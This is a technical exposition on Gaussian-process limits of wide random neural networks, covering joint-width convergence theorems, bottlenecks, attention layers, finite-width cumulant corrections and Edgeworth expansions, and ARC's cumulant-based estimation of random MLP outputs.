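The theorem requires widths to increase strictly from one network to the next, but only for convenience. In a list of networks of depth $L$, the narrowest hidden layer may grow without bound but irregularly. If infinitely many of these networks stayed farther than some tolerance from the Gaussian limit, we could pick a sequence of them in which every hidden layer is wider than in the previous network. By the theorem, that sequence would approach the limit, which is a contradiction. So for each tolerance there is a width $N$, which depends on the depth, the activation and the inputs, such that every network of depth $L$ with at least $N$ units in each hidden layer is within the tolerance, whatever the relative widths of its layers.

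The version that Matthews and colleagues presented at the 2018 conference covered only the ReLU and required the widths of the hidden layers to grow at specific rates. They conjectured that the theorem held without these restrictions, and they proved it later the same year by a new method.

### The proof by exchangeability

The proof first reduces the problem to single numbers. Convergence on a countable set of inputs follows from convergence on each finite subset. A random vector converges to a Gaussian vector exactly when every weighted sum of its entries converges to the matching Gaussian variable. It is therefore enough to study one weighted sum of outputs. Without the biases, which are Gaussian and easy to add back, it has the form

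$$S=\frac1{\sqrt{h}}\sum_{j=1}^{h}X_j,$$

with one term for each of the $h$ units in the last hidden layer.

The $X_j$ are dependent, but permuting the units does not change their joint distribution. Probabilists call such variables exchangeable. In 1958 Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher proved a central limit theorem for them, and Matthews and colleagues adapted it to a layer whose width $h(n)$ is an arbitrary strictly increasing function. If the terms have mean zero and a variance that tends to $\sigma_*^2$, then $S$ tends to a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_*^2$ under three conditions:

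1. $\mathbb E[X_1X_2]=0$.
2. $\mathbb E[X_1^2X_2^2]$ tends to $\sigma_*^4$.
3. $\mathbb E|X_1|^3$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{h(n)}$.

The covariance is exactly zero at every width because each term contains its own outgoing weights, which are independent with mean zero, so the made-up example does not apply to random networks. The 1958 theorem also allows a nonzero covariance if it shrinks faster than one over the number of terms. If the covariance in random networks were nonzero and had to meet this condition, one layer's width would limit how fast the next could grow.

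The condition on the squares deals with the dependence that remains. In the ReLU network with two hidden layers,

$$\mathbb E[X_1^2X_2^2]=\mathbb E[V_1^2]=1+\frac5{n_1},$$

which tends to 1 as $n_1$ grows, whatever $n_2$ does. The third moment is also harmless, since it stays close to 3.6 once $n_1$ is large. None of the three conditions therefore restricts the ratio of $n_1$ to $n_2$.

For general activations, Matthews and colleagues verify the conditions by induction on the layers, starting from the input. If the inputs to one layer converge in distribution, then the average in the second condition also converges, as long as rare large values do not contribute a share of it that persists as the widths grow. The linear bound on the activation prevents this, because with it, bounds on the moments at one layer give bounds at the next. The induction uses the convergence of the previous layer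 but not its speed, so the proof gives no rate.

Deeper networks converged more slowly in the simulations by Matthews and colleagues. The shape of the network can also affect the speed, though not the limit. In the bias-free ReLU network at a single input, layers of 100 and 1,000 units give an excess kurtosis of 0.17 whichever layer comes first. With $C_W=0.8$ and $C_b=0.2$, the values used in those simulations, it is 0.07 when the narrow layer comes first and 0.10 when it comes last.

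### Other weights, whole functions and other architectures

Hanin's 2021 theorem allows the weights to have any fixed distribution with mean zero and finite moments of every order, scaled by $1/\sqrt n$ as before. For example, a network has a Gaussian limit if each weight is $+\sqrt{C_W/n}$ or $-\sqrt{C_W/n}$, chosen independently with equal probability. From the second layer of weights on, the kernel recursion depends on the weight distribution only through its variance. The biases must still be Gaussian, and the activation must be absolutely continuous with a derivative that grows at most polynomially.

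With non-Gaussian weights, freezing the last hidden layer no longer makes the output exactly Gaussian, so Hanin's proof makes two approximations. Given the last hidden layer, each output is a sum of many independent terms and is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Its conditional variance is an average over the units of that layer, and the proof must show that this average settles at a constant even though the units are dependent. For any such average over $n$ units,

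$$\text{variance of the average}=\frac1n\,(\text{variance of one term})+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)(\text{covariance of two terms}).$$

The $1/n$ disposes of the variance term. The covariance of two units comes only from the fluctuations of the previous layer's average, which by induction tend to zero. In the ReLU example, writing $V_2$ for the conditional variance of the output, the formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(V_2)=\frac{5}{n_2}\Big(1+\frac5{n_1}\Big)+\frac5{n_1}.$$

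The $5/n_1$ at the end comes from the dependence between units. At equal widths it is about as large as the contribution from the independent fluctuations, so it has to be included in a proof, but both go to zero as the widths grow.

Hanin's theorem also covers convergence of whole functions, as does that of Bracale and colleagues for Gaussian weights and layers of equal width. Convergence at countably many inputs does not imply convergence of whole functions. For example, a random function on the interval from 0 to 1 might be zero except for a spike of height 1 and width $1/n$ at a random place. Any given input lies in the spike with probability at most $1/n$, so the function converges to zero at every finite set of inputs, but its maximum is 1 for every $n$. To exclude such spikes, Bracale and colleagues bound the average difference between the outputs at two nearby inputs by a small amount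 that does not depend on the width, assuming that the activation is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. They also show that the limiting random functions are continuous, and nearly as regular as functions of bounded slope.

*Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) goes beyond fully connected networks. It uses Greg Yang's formalism, which writes a network as a program whose lines each multiply a vector by a random matrix or apply a function coordinate by coordinate. Several lines may use the same matrix, as in a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every time step. Yang had proved a limit theorem without a rate for a broad class of these programs. For Gaussian weights and Lipschitz activations, the paper bounds the Wasserstein distance to the Gaussian limit by a constant times the sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over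 all hidden widths $n$. The bound goes to zero whenever the smallest hidden width goes to infinity, so it too requires no particular relation between the widths.

The hypotheses of the theorems with joint growth compare as follows.

| Theorem | Hidden widths | Weights | Activation | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews and colleagues | All grow, at any rates | Gaussian | Continuous, at most linear growth | Any countable set |
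| Bracale and colleagues | Equal, growing together | Gaussian | Lipschitz | Whole functions |
| Hanin | All grow, at any rates | Mean zero, all moments finite | Derivative with at most polynomial growth | Whole functions on a closed and bounded set |
| Agazzi and colleagues | The smallest goes to infinity | Gaussian | Lipschitz | Finite set |

### Layers that stay narrow

All these theorems keep the numbers of inputs and outputs fixed and let every hidden width go to infinity. The formula for $\operatorname{Var}(V_2)$ shows why one narrow layer is enough to prevent a Gaussian limit. If $n_1$ stays at 10, the variance of $V_2$ never falls below 0.5 and the excess kurtosis of the output never falls below 1.5, however large $n_2$ becomes. Widening a later layer averages out only the fluctuations that layer adds, because all its units share the random factor from the narrow layer.

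Some architectures have narrow layers by design, such as autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a layer with few units. In *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) keep one or more hidden layers, the bottlenecks, at fixed width while the others grow. The bottlenecks divide the network into parts, each of which tends to a Gaussian process. The whole network tends to the composition of these processes, in which the random output of one is the input to the next. Statisticians already called such compositions deep Gaussian processes. The output is Gaussian given the values at the last bottleneck, but those values are random, so the overall distribution of the output is not Gaussian.

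The proof of this result needs more than the theorem of Matthews and colleagues, which holds at inputs chosen in advance. The part of the network after a bottleneck receives random inputs that could be anywhere, so Agrawal and colleagues prove that this part converges in distribution uniformly over every closed and bounded set of inputs.

A bottleneck also makes the outputs of a network depend on each other in the limit. In the bias-free ReLU network with a bottleneck of $k$ units and all other layers infinitely wide, the squares of two outputs at the same input have correlation $5/(2k+15)$, which is 0.14 for $k=10$. Adding infinitely wide layers after the bottleneck does not change this correlation. In the more general setting that Agrawal and colleagues analyse, the correlation tends to zero as the number of infinitely wide layers after the bottleneck grows if the variance of the weights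 is on one side of a critical value. On the other side, it persists and still depends on the inputs.

Agrawal and colleagues find that the persistence also lets a very deep network with a bottleneck distinguish between inputs in the second regime. In an infinitely wide ReLU network without a bottleneck, the correlation between the outputs at any two inputs tends to 1 as the depth grows (for inputs at a right angle, its first values are 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60), so a very deep network can no longer distinguish between them.

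### Heavy-tailed weights

The theorems also require the weights to have light enough tails. If the probability that a weight exceeds $t$ falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<2$, the variance is infinite, and the weights must be scaled by $n^{-1/\alpha}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. With one hidden layer, the output then tends to an $\alpha$-stable process, which has heavy tails of the same kind. Neal's example of Cauchy weights is the case $\alpha=1$. Matthews and colleagues mention this family of limits as a way to avoid Gaussian behaviour on purpose.

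A Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom has finite variance, so Neal's argument covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weights drawn from this distribution. The distribution's third absolute moment is infinite, however, so Hanin's theorem for deep networks does not apply. The Gaussian limit may still hold for deep networks with these weights, because Hanin shows that his moment condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

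### Attention layers with a fixed number of heads

In a bottleneck, a layer with few units is easy to spot. In an attention layer, the central component of the transformer networks behind current language models, the part that stays small is less obvious. The layer takes a sequence of $s$ tokens (words or pieces of words), each in the form of a vector of $n$ numbers. For each token it computes a weighted average over the sequence:

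$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{s}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_{k}e^{p_{ik}}},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The queries $q_i$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ are the token vectors multiplied by three random matrices. One attention computation with these vectors is called a head. A layer usually runs several heads, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs with another matrix.

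The table of scores $p_{ij}$ has $s^2$ entries however large the width $n$ becomes. Each score is a sum of $n$ random products divided by $\sqrt n$, so by a central limit theorem it tends to a Gaussian variable, not to a constant. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ therefore stay random in the limit, and all $n$ coordinates of $y_i$ share them. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, explain that neither kind of proof works as a result. The second condition of the exchangeable theorem fails because the squares of two coordinates remain correlated, and Gaussian conditioning fails because the conditional covariance does not converge to a constant. They sampled a single head at width 1,000 and found that its distribution was clearly not Gaussian. With 100 heads the output was close to Gaussian. They proved that a Gaussian limit does exist if the number of heads goes to infinity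 along with the width, because each head has its own random scores and the sum over heads averages over them.

Yang had proposed another way to get a Gaussian limit, by dividing the scores by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. All the scores then tend to zero, so every token in a sequence of length $s$ gets the same weight $1/s$, and the layer averages over the sequence. Hron and colleagues suggest using the same random matrix for queries and keys, so that similar tokens get larger weights even in the limit. But they also show that no choice of initial query and key weights under this scaling can reproduce the kernel of a convolutional network, although trained attention layers often learn to compute something like a convolution.

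Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, found the layer's exact limit for the standard scaling and a fixed number of heads. In this limit, the scores are jointly Gaussian and independent of the values. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian with a variance that depends on them. In simulations with four tokens and two heads, the gap between the layer's output and this limit shrank steadily as the width grew from 16 to 1,024. The limit also matched simulations at width 256 with 1 head and with 256 heads.

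Their formula can be used to calculate how far the limit is from Gaussian. For two tokens with uncorrelated inputs and all variances set to 1, the conditional variance for one head is $A_{11}^2+A_{12}^2$, which lies between 1/2 and 1. It has mean 0.637 and variance 0.0162, so the output's excess kurtosis is 0.12 for one head and $0.12/H$ for $H$ heads. By this measure, a single head of infinite width is about as far from Gaussian as a ReLU layer of 125 units. Eight heads, the number in the original transformer, correspond to 1,000 ReLU units. The departure is small in this example, but increasing the width does not remove it. A fully connected layer placed on top would also be non-Gaussian, because its conditional variance depends on the same scores.

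Sakai and colleagues treat one attention layer and say that extending their result to several is difficult. The bound of Agazzi and colleagues extends to attention, but only when the scores are divided by $n$. Their proof needs the averages that enter each conditional covariance to approach constants, and the scores do not approach constants under the standard scaling.

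## Corrections in powers of one over the width

A bottleneck, or an attention layer with few heads, keeps the conditional covariance random no matter how wide the other layers become. In a fully connected network, the conditional covariance converges to a constant as the hidden layers grow, but at any finite width it varies from one draw of the weights to the next. When the weights are Gaussian, this variation is the only source of non-Gaussianity. The variance of the conditional covariance is of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, so the Gaussian limit can be corrected term by term in powers of $1/n$.

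### A Gaussian with a random covariance

Take a random network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ and Gaussian weights. As with one hidden layer, freezing the hidden layers makes the outputs jointly Gaussian at any width, and the covariance of one output at two inputs is

$$V_L(x,x')=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z_j(x)\big)\,\sigma\big(z_j(x')\big),$$

where $z_j$ is the input to unit $j$ of the last hidden layer. This is the conditional covariance. We write $V_L$ for $V_L(x,x)$, the conditional variance at a single input.

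A single output at a single input has the same distribution as $\sqrt{V_L}\,g$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian independent of $V_L$. Its second moment is $\mathbb E[V_L]$ and its fourth moment is $3\,\mathbb E[V_L^2]$, so its fourth cumulant is

$$3\,\mathbb E[V_L^2]-3\,\mathbb E[V_L]^2=3\operatorname{Var}(V_L).$$

Dividing by the squared variance gives an excess kurtosis of $3\operatorname{Var}(V_L)/\mathbb E[V_L]^2$.

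If $V_L$ does not vary, the output at one input is exactly Gaussian. This happens with the activation that equals $+1$ for positive inputs and $-1$ for negative ones. Its square is always 1, so $V_L=C_b+C_W$ in every draw, even if each hidden layer has a single unit. The same network's outputs at two inputs are not jointly Gaussian. Suppose it has one hidden layer, no biases and $C_W=1$, and the inputs $x$ and $x'$ are orthogonal with unit length. Then $V_1(x,x')$ is the average of $n$ independent random signs and has variance $1/n$, so the sum $f(x)+f(x')$ has conditional variance $2+2V_1(x,x')$ and excess kurtosis $3/n$.

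A general formula covers any four outputs, possibly from different output units $i_1,\dots,i_4$ and at different inputs. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, the average of a product of four is a sum over the three ways of splitting them into two pairs, each way contributing the product of two covariances. Applying this with the hidden layers frozen, averaging over them, and subtracting the products of the average covariances leaves

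$$\kappa=\delta_{i_1i_2}\delta_{i_3i_4}\operatorname{Cov}\big[V_L(x_1,x_2),V_L(x_3,x_4)\big]+\text{the same for the other two pairings},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to all higher cumulants. They credit the short version of their proof to the language model Claude Opus 5.5.

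The formula also measures the dependence between two different output units at the same input. If each output appears twice, one of the three pairings survives, and the joint fourth cumulant equals $\operatorname{Var}(V_L)$. To first order, Nica and Ortmann find that their joint density is the product of the two separate densities times

$$1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V_L)}{4}(x^2-1)(y^2-1)$$

when both have variance 1. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the density at the point where both outputs equal 2 is about a tenth higher than it would be if they were independent.

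Applying the earlier formula for the variance of an average to each hidden layer in turn shows that, at a fixed depth, the fourth cumulant is a sum of finitely many terms of order $1/n$.

### The Edgeworth expansion

The fourth cumulant also determines the leading correction to the density. Choose the scale so that $\mathbb E[V_L]=1$, and let $\varphi_v$ be the density of a Gaussian with variance $v$. The density of the output is the average of $\varphi_v$ over the random value $v=V_L$. Since $\varphi_v$ satisfies the heat equation, its derivative with respect to $v$ is half its second derivative with respect to $x$. Expanding around $v=1$, with $\varphi=\varphi_1$, gives

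$$\varphi_v=\varphi+\frac{v-1}{2}\,\varphi''+\frac{(v-1)^2}{8}\,\varphi''''+\dots$$

The linear term averages to zero. The quadratic term averages to $\operatorname{Var}(V_L)/8$ times $\varphi''''$, and $\varphi''''=(x^4-6x^2+3)\,\varphi$. If $\kappa$ now stands for the excess kurtosis $3\operatorname{Var}(V_L)$, the corrected density is

$$p(x)=\varphi(x)\Big[1+\frac{\kappa}{24}\,(x^4-6x^2+3)\Big].$$

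The polynomial in brackets is the fourth Hermite polynomial, $H_4$. (Differentiating $\varphi$ $k$ times multiplies it by the $k$th Hermite polynomial, up to a sign.) Statisticians have long used such series, called Edgeworth expansions, for sums of independent variables. Nica and Ortmann call the corrected density para-Gaussian. It integrates to 1 and has variance 1 and fourth moment $3+\kappa$, as it should.

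The polynomial is positive for $|x|<0.742$, negative for $0.742<|x|<2.334$, and positive for $|x|>2.334$. Compared with a Gaussian of the same variance, the output is more often close to zero or very large in magnitude, and less often in between.

The total variation distance from the Gaussian is the integral of the correction over the region where it is positive. Because $(x^4-6x^2+3)\,\varphi$ is the derivative of $-(x^3-3x)\,\varphi$, one only has to evaluate $(x^3-3x)\,\varphi$ at the sign changes, where its size is 0.551 and 0.150. The leading term is

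$$\frac{\kappa}{24}\cdot2\,(0.551+0.150)\approx0.058\,\kappa .$$

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, $\kappa=15/n$ and the distance is about $0.875/n$, or 0.009 at width 100. The earlier value of $0.34/n$ comes from the same formula, which gives a Kolmogorov distance of $0.023\,\kappa$.

Even when the total variation distance is small, the relative error in the tails can be larger. A Gaussian variable is more than three standard deviations from zero with probability 0.27%. At width 100, the corrected density gives 0.37% and the true probability is about 0.36%, so outputs this large occur about a third more often than in the Gaussian limit.

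*Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* (Antognini, 2019) derives the expansion for one hidden layer by a different route, the renormalization group. Physicists use this method to follow how the description of a system changes with scale. Each step replaces every pair of hidden units with a single unit that contributes their sum, divided by $\sqrt2$ to keep the variance the same. A Gaussian does not change under this step, and a small deviation of the form $H_k\varphi$ shrinks by the factor $2^{1-k/2}$. A layer of $n$ units allows $\log_2 n$ steps, after which the deviation is proportional to $n^{1-k/2}$, which is $1/\sqrt n$ for the third Hermite polynomial, $1/n$ for the fourth and $1/n^2$ for the sixth. The third-order deviation vanishes if the weights have a symmetric distribution.

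Antognini tested the prediction on $10^8$ random ReLU networks of width 128, with the input fixed at 1. The difference between the cumulative distribution of the outputs and that of a Gaussian had the predicted shape, $(x^3-3x)\,\varphi$. The weights were uniformly distributed, which gives them lighter tails than Gaussian weights, and a direct calculation gives an excess kurtosis of $3.48/n$ instead of $15/n$. At width 128, $3.48/n$ is 0.0272, and Antognini's fitted coefficient corresponds to 0.0276. With $10^7$ networks at each of a range of widths from 8 to 148, the size of the deviation fell as $n^{-1.07}$, slightly faster than $1/n$ because the narrowest networks depart from the $1/n$ law.

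For several inputs, the fourth derivative becomes a sum of mixed fourth derivatives of the joint Gaussian density, each weighted by a joint fourth cumulant. Lu (2023) wrote the density in this form in *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* and showed that integrating out one output leaves a density of the same form for the others. The corrected densities for different sets of inputs are therefore consistent with one another, as the finite-dimensional distributions of a random function must be.

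### From one layer to the next

In a deep network, the inputs to each layer after the first are already slightly non-Gaussian, so the fourth cumulant has to be computed layer by layer. *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (Yaida, 2019) gives a recursion that does this for general activations. The recursion starts from the inputs to the first hidden layer, which are exactly Gaussian at any width because they are sums of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients. It then computes the limit kernel, a correction of order $1/n$ to the covariance, and the fourth cumulants at each layer.

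For a single input, the recursion for the fourth cumulant follows from the law of total variance. Let $V_\ell$ be the conditional variance of the inputs to layer $\ell+1$. Given $V_{\ell-1}=v$, the units of layer $\ell$ receive independent Gaussian inputs with variance $v$, so the mean of $V_\ell$ is

$$F(v)=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\sqrt v\,g)^2\big].$$

Then, exactly,

$$\operatorname{Var}(V_\ell)=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(V_\ell\mid V_{\ell-1})\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(F(V_{\ell-1})\big).$$

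In a wide network $V_{\ell-1}$ stays close to its limit $K^{(\ell)}$, so we can replace it by $K^{(\ell)}$ in the first term and replace $F$ by its tangent in the second. With $z$ a Gaussian of variance $K^{(\ell)}$, this gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(V_\ell)=\frac{C_W^2}{n_\ell}\operatorname{Var}\big[\sigma(z)^2\big]+\chi_\ell^2\,\operatorname{Var}(V_{\ell-1})+O(n^{-2}),\qquad \chi_\ell=F'\big(K^{(\ell)}\big).$$

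The recursion starts from $\operatorname{Var}(V_0)=0$, and three times $\operatorname{Var}(V_L)$ is the fourth cumulant of the output.

The term with $1/n_\ell$ is the variation that layer $\ell$ adds by averaging over a finite number of units. It depends on how much the squared activation varies from unit to unit. With $C_W=1$ and $K^{(\ell)}=1$, the term is $5/n$ for the ReLU with its factor $\sqrt2$, $2/n$ for a linear activation, zero for the random signs above, and $(1/p-1)/n$ for the rare-firing units in the earlier example.

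The other term is variation inherited from the earlier layers. A small error in the variance entering layer $\ell$ is multiplied by $\chi_\ell$ in the variance leaving it. For the ReLU network with $C_W=1$ and no biases, $F(v)=v$ and $\chi_\ell=1$, so each layer passes on all the variation it receives and adds its own. With $C_W=0.8$ and $C_b=0.2$, $F(v)=0.2+0.8v$, so each layer multiplies the inherited error by 0.8 and the variance of that error by 0.64. At width 100, the excess kurtosis of this second network levels off just below 0.3 as the depth grows, while that of the network with $C_W=1$ grows by at least 0.15 with every layer.

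Like Antognini, Yaida compares the recursion to the renormalization group, but Yaida treats the layers as the scales. The fourth cumulants change from layer to layer the way the strength of an interaction in physics changes with the distance at which it is measured.

With several inputs, the conditional covariance is a matrix, and its mean can also differ from the limit kernel once there are two or more hidden layers. The mean of $V_\ell$ is the average of $F(V_{\ell-1})$, which differs from $F$ of the average if $F$ is curved. For the ReLU network with one input, $F$ is a straight line, so the mean does not shift. For two unit inputs at a right angle and two hidden layers of width $n$, a second-order expansion gives an output covariance of about $0.494-0.286/n$. This is 0.491 at width 100, so the shift here matters much less than the fourth cumulant.

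Keeping only the terms of order $1/n$ can also miss a dependence altogether. Nica and Ortmann solved the recursion exactly for linear networks. In these networks, if two inputs are orthogonal, the square of one output unit at the first input and the square of a different output unit at the second have zero covariance to order $1/n$. With eight hidden layers of width 32, the exact covariance is about 0.059, compared with 0.62 for two units at the same input.

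Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed the recursions much further in their 2022 book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, treating several inputs at once, the derivatives of the network with respect to its parameters, and the leading changes during training. They worked at the level of rigour usual in physics, without bounding the terms they dropped.

In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, Hanin (2023) proved much of the book's material on random networks, but wrote that many of the book's results are well beyond what mathematicians can currently prove. The main theorem covers networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights and biases and hidden widths all proportional to $n$. The activation needs a derivative of some order that grows at most polynomially, and must either be smooth or have a limit kernel that is invertible on the chosen inputs.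 Under these conditions, all odd cumulants of the outputs are zero, and the cumulants of order $2k$ are of order $n^{1-k}$.

The exponent comes from the conditional covariance. The $2k$th cumulant of a Gaussian with a random variance is a fixed multiple of the $k$th cumulant of that variance. The $k$th cumulant of an average of $n$ independent, identically distributed terms is $n^{1-k}$ times the $k$th cumulant of one term. The units of a hidden layer are not independent, and the main work in Hanin's proof is to show that their dependence is too weak to change this order in $n$.

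The coefficients of these powers can be large. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants of the output are exactly $15/n$, $660/n^2$ and $58{,}590/n^3$. At width 1,000 these are 0.015, 0.00066 and 0.00006. At width 100 they are 0.15, 0.066 and 0.059, so the eighth cumulant is only slightly smaller than the sixth. The Edgeworth expansion divides these cumulants by 24, 720 and 40,320, so their direct effect on the density still falls quickly as the order increases.

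### The ReLU network at one input

For the ReLU network with $\sigma(t)=\sqrt2\max(0,t)$, $C_W=1$, no biases and a unit input, the fourth cumulant has an exact formula. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so $\sigma(\sqrt v\,g)^2=v\,\sigma(g)^2$. The conditional variance therefore changes from one layer to the next by a random factor that does not depend on the earlier layers:

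$$V_\ell=V_{\ell-1}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma(g_j)^2,\qquad V_0=1,$$

where the $g_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. Each $\sigma(g_j)^2$ equals $2g_j^2$ half of the time and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, its second moment is $\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot3=6$, and its variance is 5. The average of $n$ of them has mean 1 and second moment $1+5/n$. The factors of different layers are independent, so their second moments multiply, and $\mathbb E[V_L^2]=(1+5/n)^L$. The excess kurtosis of the output is

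$$\kappa=3\Big[\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L-1\Big].$$

If the hidden widths differ, the power is replaced by the product of $1+5/n_\ell$ over the layers. The next table gives the result for $n=100$ and the first-order value $15L/n$ from the recursion. It also compares the estimate $0.058\,\kappa$ with the actual total variation distance from the standard Gaussian, computed by numerical integration over the distribution of $V_L$.

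| Hidden layers $L$ | Excess kurtosis | First-order value $15L/n$ | Estimate $0.058\,\kappa$ | Actual total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 0.084 | 0.062 |

The leading terms are accurate to within a few percent for networks with one or two hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the first-order recursion underestimates the kurtosis by about a sixth, and the estimate of the distance is too high by about a third. The expansion becomes less accurate with depth because its terms grow with the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$.

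When the kurtosis $\kappa$ exceeds 4, the corrected density is negative near $x=\pm\sqrt3$, so it is no longer a probability density. The polynomial $x^4-6x^2+3$ has its minimum, $-6$, at these points, which makes the factor in brackets $1-\kappa/4$. For the ReLU network, $\kappa$ exceeds 4 with 18 or more hidden layers at width 100 and with four or more at width 20. With one hidden layer, it does so only at widths of three or less.

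### How much error remains after the correction

Yaida's recursion and Hanin's theorem describe cumulants, but two distributions having close cumulants does not alone bound the total variation distance between them. Two papers from 2026 gave total variation bounds for the corrected density.

Nica and Ortmann study the joint distribution of any fixed number of outputs at a finite set of inputs. They assume that the activation is polynomially bounded and that the limit kernel is invertible on those inputs at every layer. Under these assumptions, the total variation distance to a Gaussian with the same covariance is $O(n^{-1})$, a rate others had already proved. Correcting the Gaussian with the fourth cumulants reduces the distance to $O(n^{-2})$.

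Their proof carries out the expansion in $v$ for matrices. They average any bounded test function under a Gaussian whose covariance moves in a straight line from the mean of the conditional covariance to its random value, and expand this average along the line. The zeroth-order term is the Gaussian approximation. The first-order term averages to zero because the expansion starts from the mean covariance at width $n$ rather than the limit kernel. The second-order term gives the correction with the fourth Hermite polynomials. The third-order term involves the third cumulants of the conditional covariance, which are of order $n^{-2}$ by Hanin's estimates.

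For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the distance that remains after the correction is about $4.8/n^2$, estimated from the next terms of the expansion. At width 100 this is 0.0005, compared with 0.009 for the plain Gaussian. Nica and Ortmann also simulated the output of ReLU networks of width 100 with 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers, using about 17 million samples at each depth. The corrected density fitted the histograms better than the standard Gaussian, although the deviation from the Gaussian grew with depth.

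Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, had bounded the error at every order a few months earlier, in May. For a single output whose limit has variance 1, Celli's expansion is

$$\varphi(x)\Big[1+\sum_{k=1}^{2m-1}\frac{\mathbb E\big[(V_L-1)^k\big]}{k!\,2^k}\,H_{2k}(x)\Big],$$

which is the Taylor series in $v$ carried further. The total variation distance between this and the true distribution is at most a constant times $n^{-m}$, for every whole number $m$. For $m=1$ and $\mathbb E[V_L]=1$ the expansion is the plain Gaussian, and for $m=2$ it runs up to the sixth Hermite polynomial.

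Celli also proved a lower bound of a constant times $n^{-m}$ when the expansion starts from the mean of the conditional covariance, so the exponent cannot be improved. Adding the sixth Hermite polynomial to Nica and Ortmann's correction does not change the rate $n^{-2}$, because the coefficient of the eighth polynomial, which contains the square of the variance of $V_L$, is also of order $n^{-2}$.

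These rates have unknown constants. Celli gives an explicit constant in a general theorem for Gaussian vectors with a random covariance. But applying the theorem to a network requires bounds on high moments of the conditional covariance, and the constants in those bounds are unspecified.

At a given width, adding terms to the expansion does not always make it more accurate. The Taylor series of $\varphi_v$ around $v=1$ converges only for $v<2$, and in a ReLU network $V_L$ can exceed 2 at any width. The full series therefore diverges, and the expansion is useful only if truncated early. At width 100, $V_L$ exceeds 2 in about 8% of networks with eight hidden layers, but practically never in networks with one.

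Celli reports that in plots for one hidden layer, the approximation with the eighth Hermite polynomial is the best at very large widths but gets worse at small ones. Celli attributes this to the oscillations of high-degree polynomials. The plots probably exaggerate the problem, because the coefficient of the eighth polynomial printed in Celli's example is nearly sixty times as large at width 20 as the one given by the general formula, $25/(128n^2)+93/(64n^3)$.

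### Averages over inputs instead of weights

Cumulants can also replace sampling when the weights are known. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of one network with random weights over Gaussian inputs. The weights are now fixed and the input varies, the reverse of the setting so far, and an algorithm has to compute the average from that network's weights. The usual method is to run many random inputs through the network and average the results.

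Wu and colleagues' algorithm approximates the distribution of a network's activations layer by layer, tracking cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. It starts with the input distribution, whose covariance is the identity and whose other cumulants are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants by an exact linear rule. At each activation function, the algorithm expands powers of the function in Hermite polynomials to approximate the output's cumulants from the input's. After the last layer, it returns its estimate of the mean output. Setting $K=2$ treats the activations as jointly Gaussian, and a higher $K$ adds corrections for their non-Gaussianity.

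At fixed depth, the mean squared error is of order $n^{-K}$. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with polynomial activations, their best algorithm reaches a given small error with fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to $n$. The proof does not determine the constants, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a shorter account of the same work, points out that the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width.

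Wu and colleagues therefore tested ReLU networks of width 256, using $2^{34}$ random inputs to determine the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error relative to the output variance is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, which would again make the depth-to-width ratio the small quantity in the expansion. However, the code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it.

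The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a unit's input exceeds 3 in networks of width 256. With the computation needed to run 5,695 random inputs, sampling cannot usefully estimate probabilities much below one in 5,695. The algorithm with $K=3$ had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller.

In June 2026 the Center opened a public contest to improve on these algorithms, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for its later rounds. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes the opening task, which uses ReLU networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the depth at which the $K=4$ version had performed worse than sampling.

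## Depth against width

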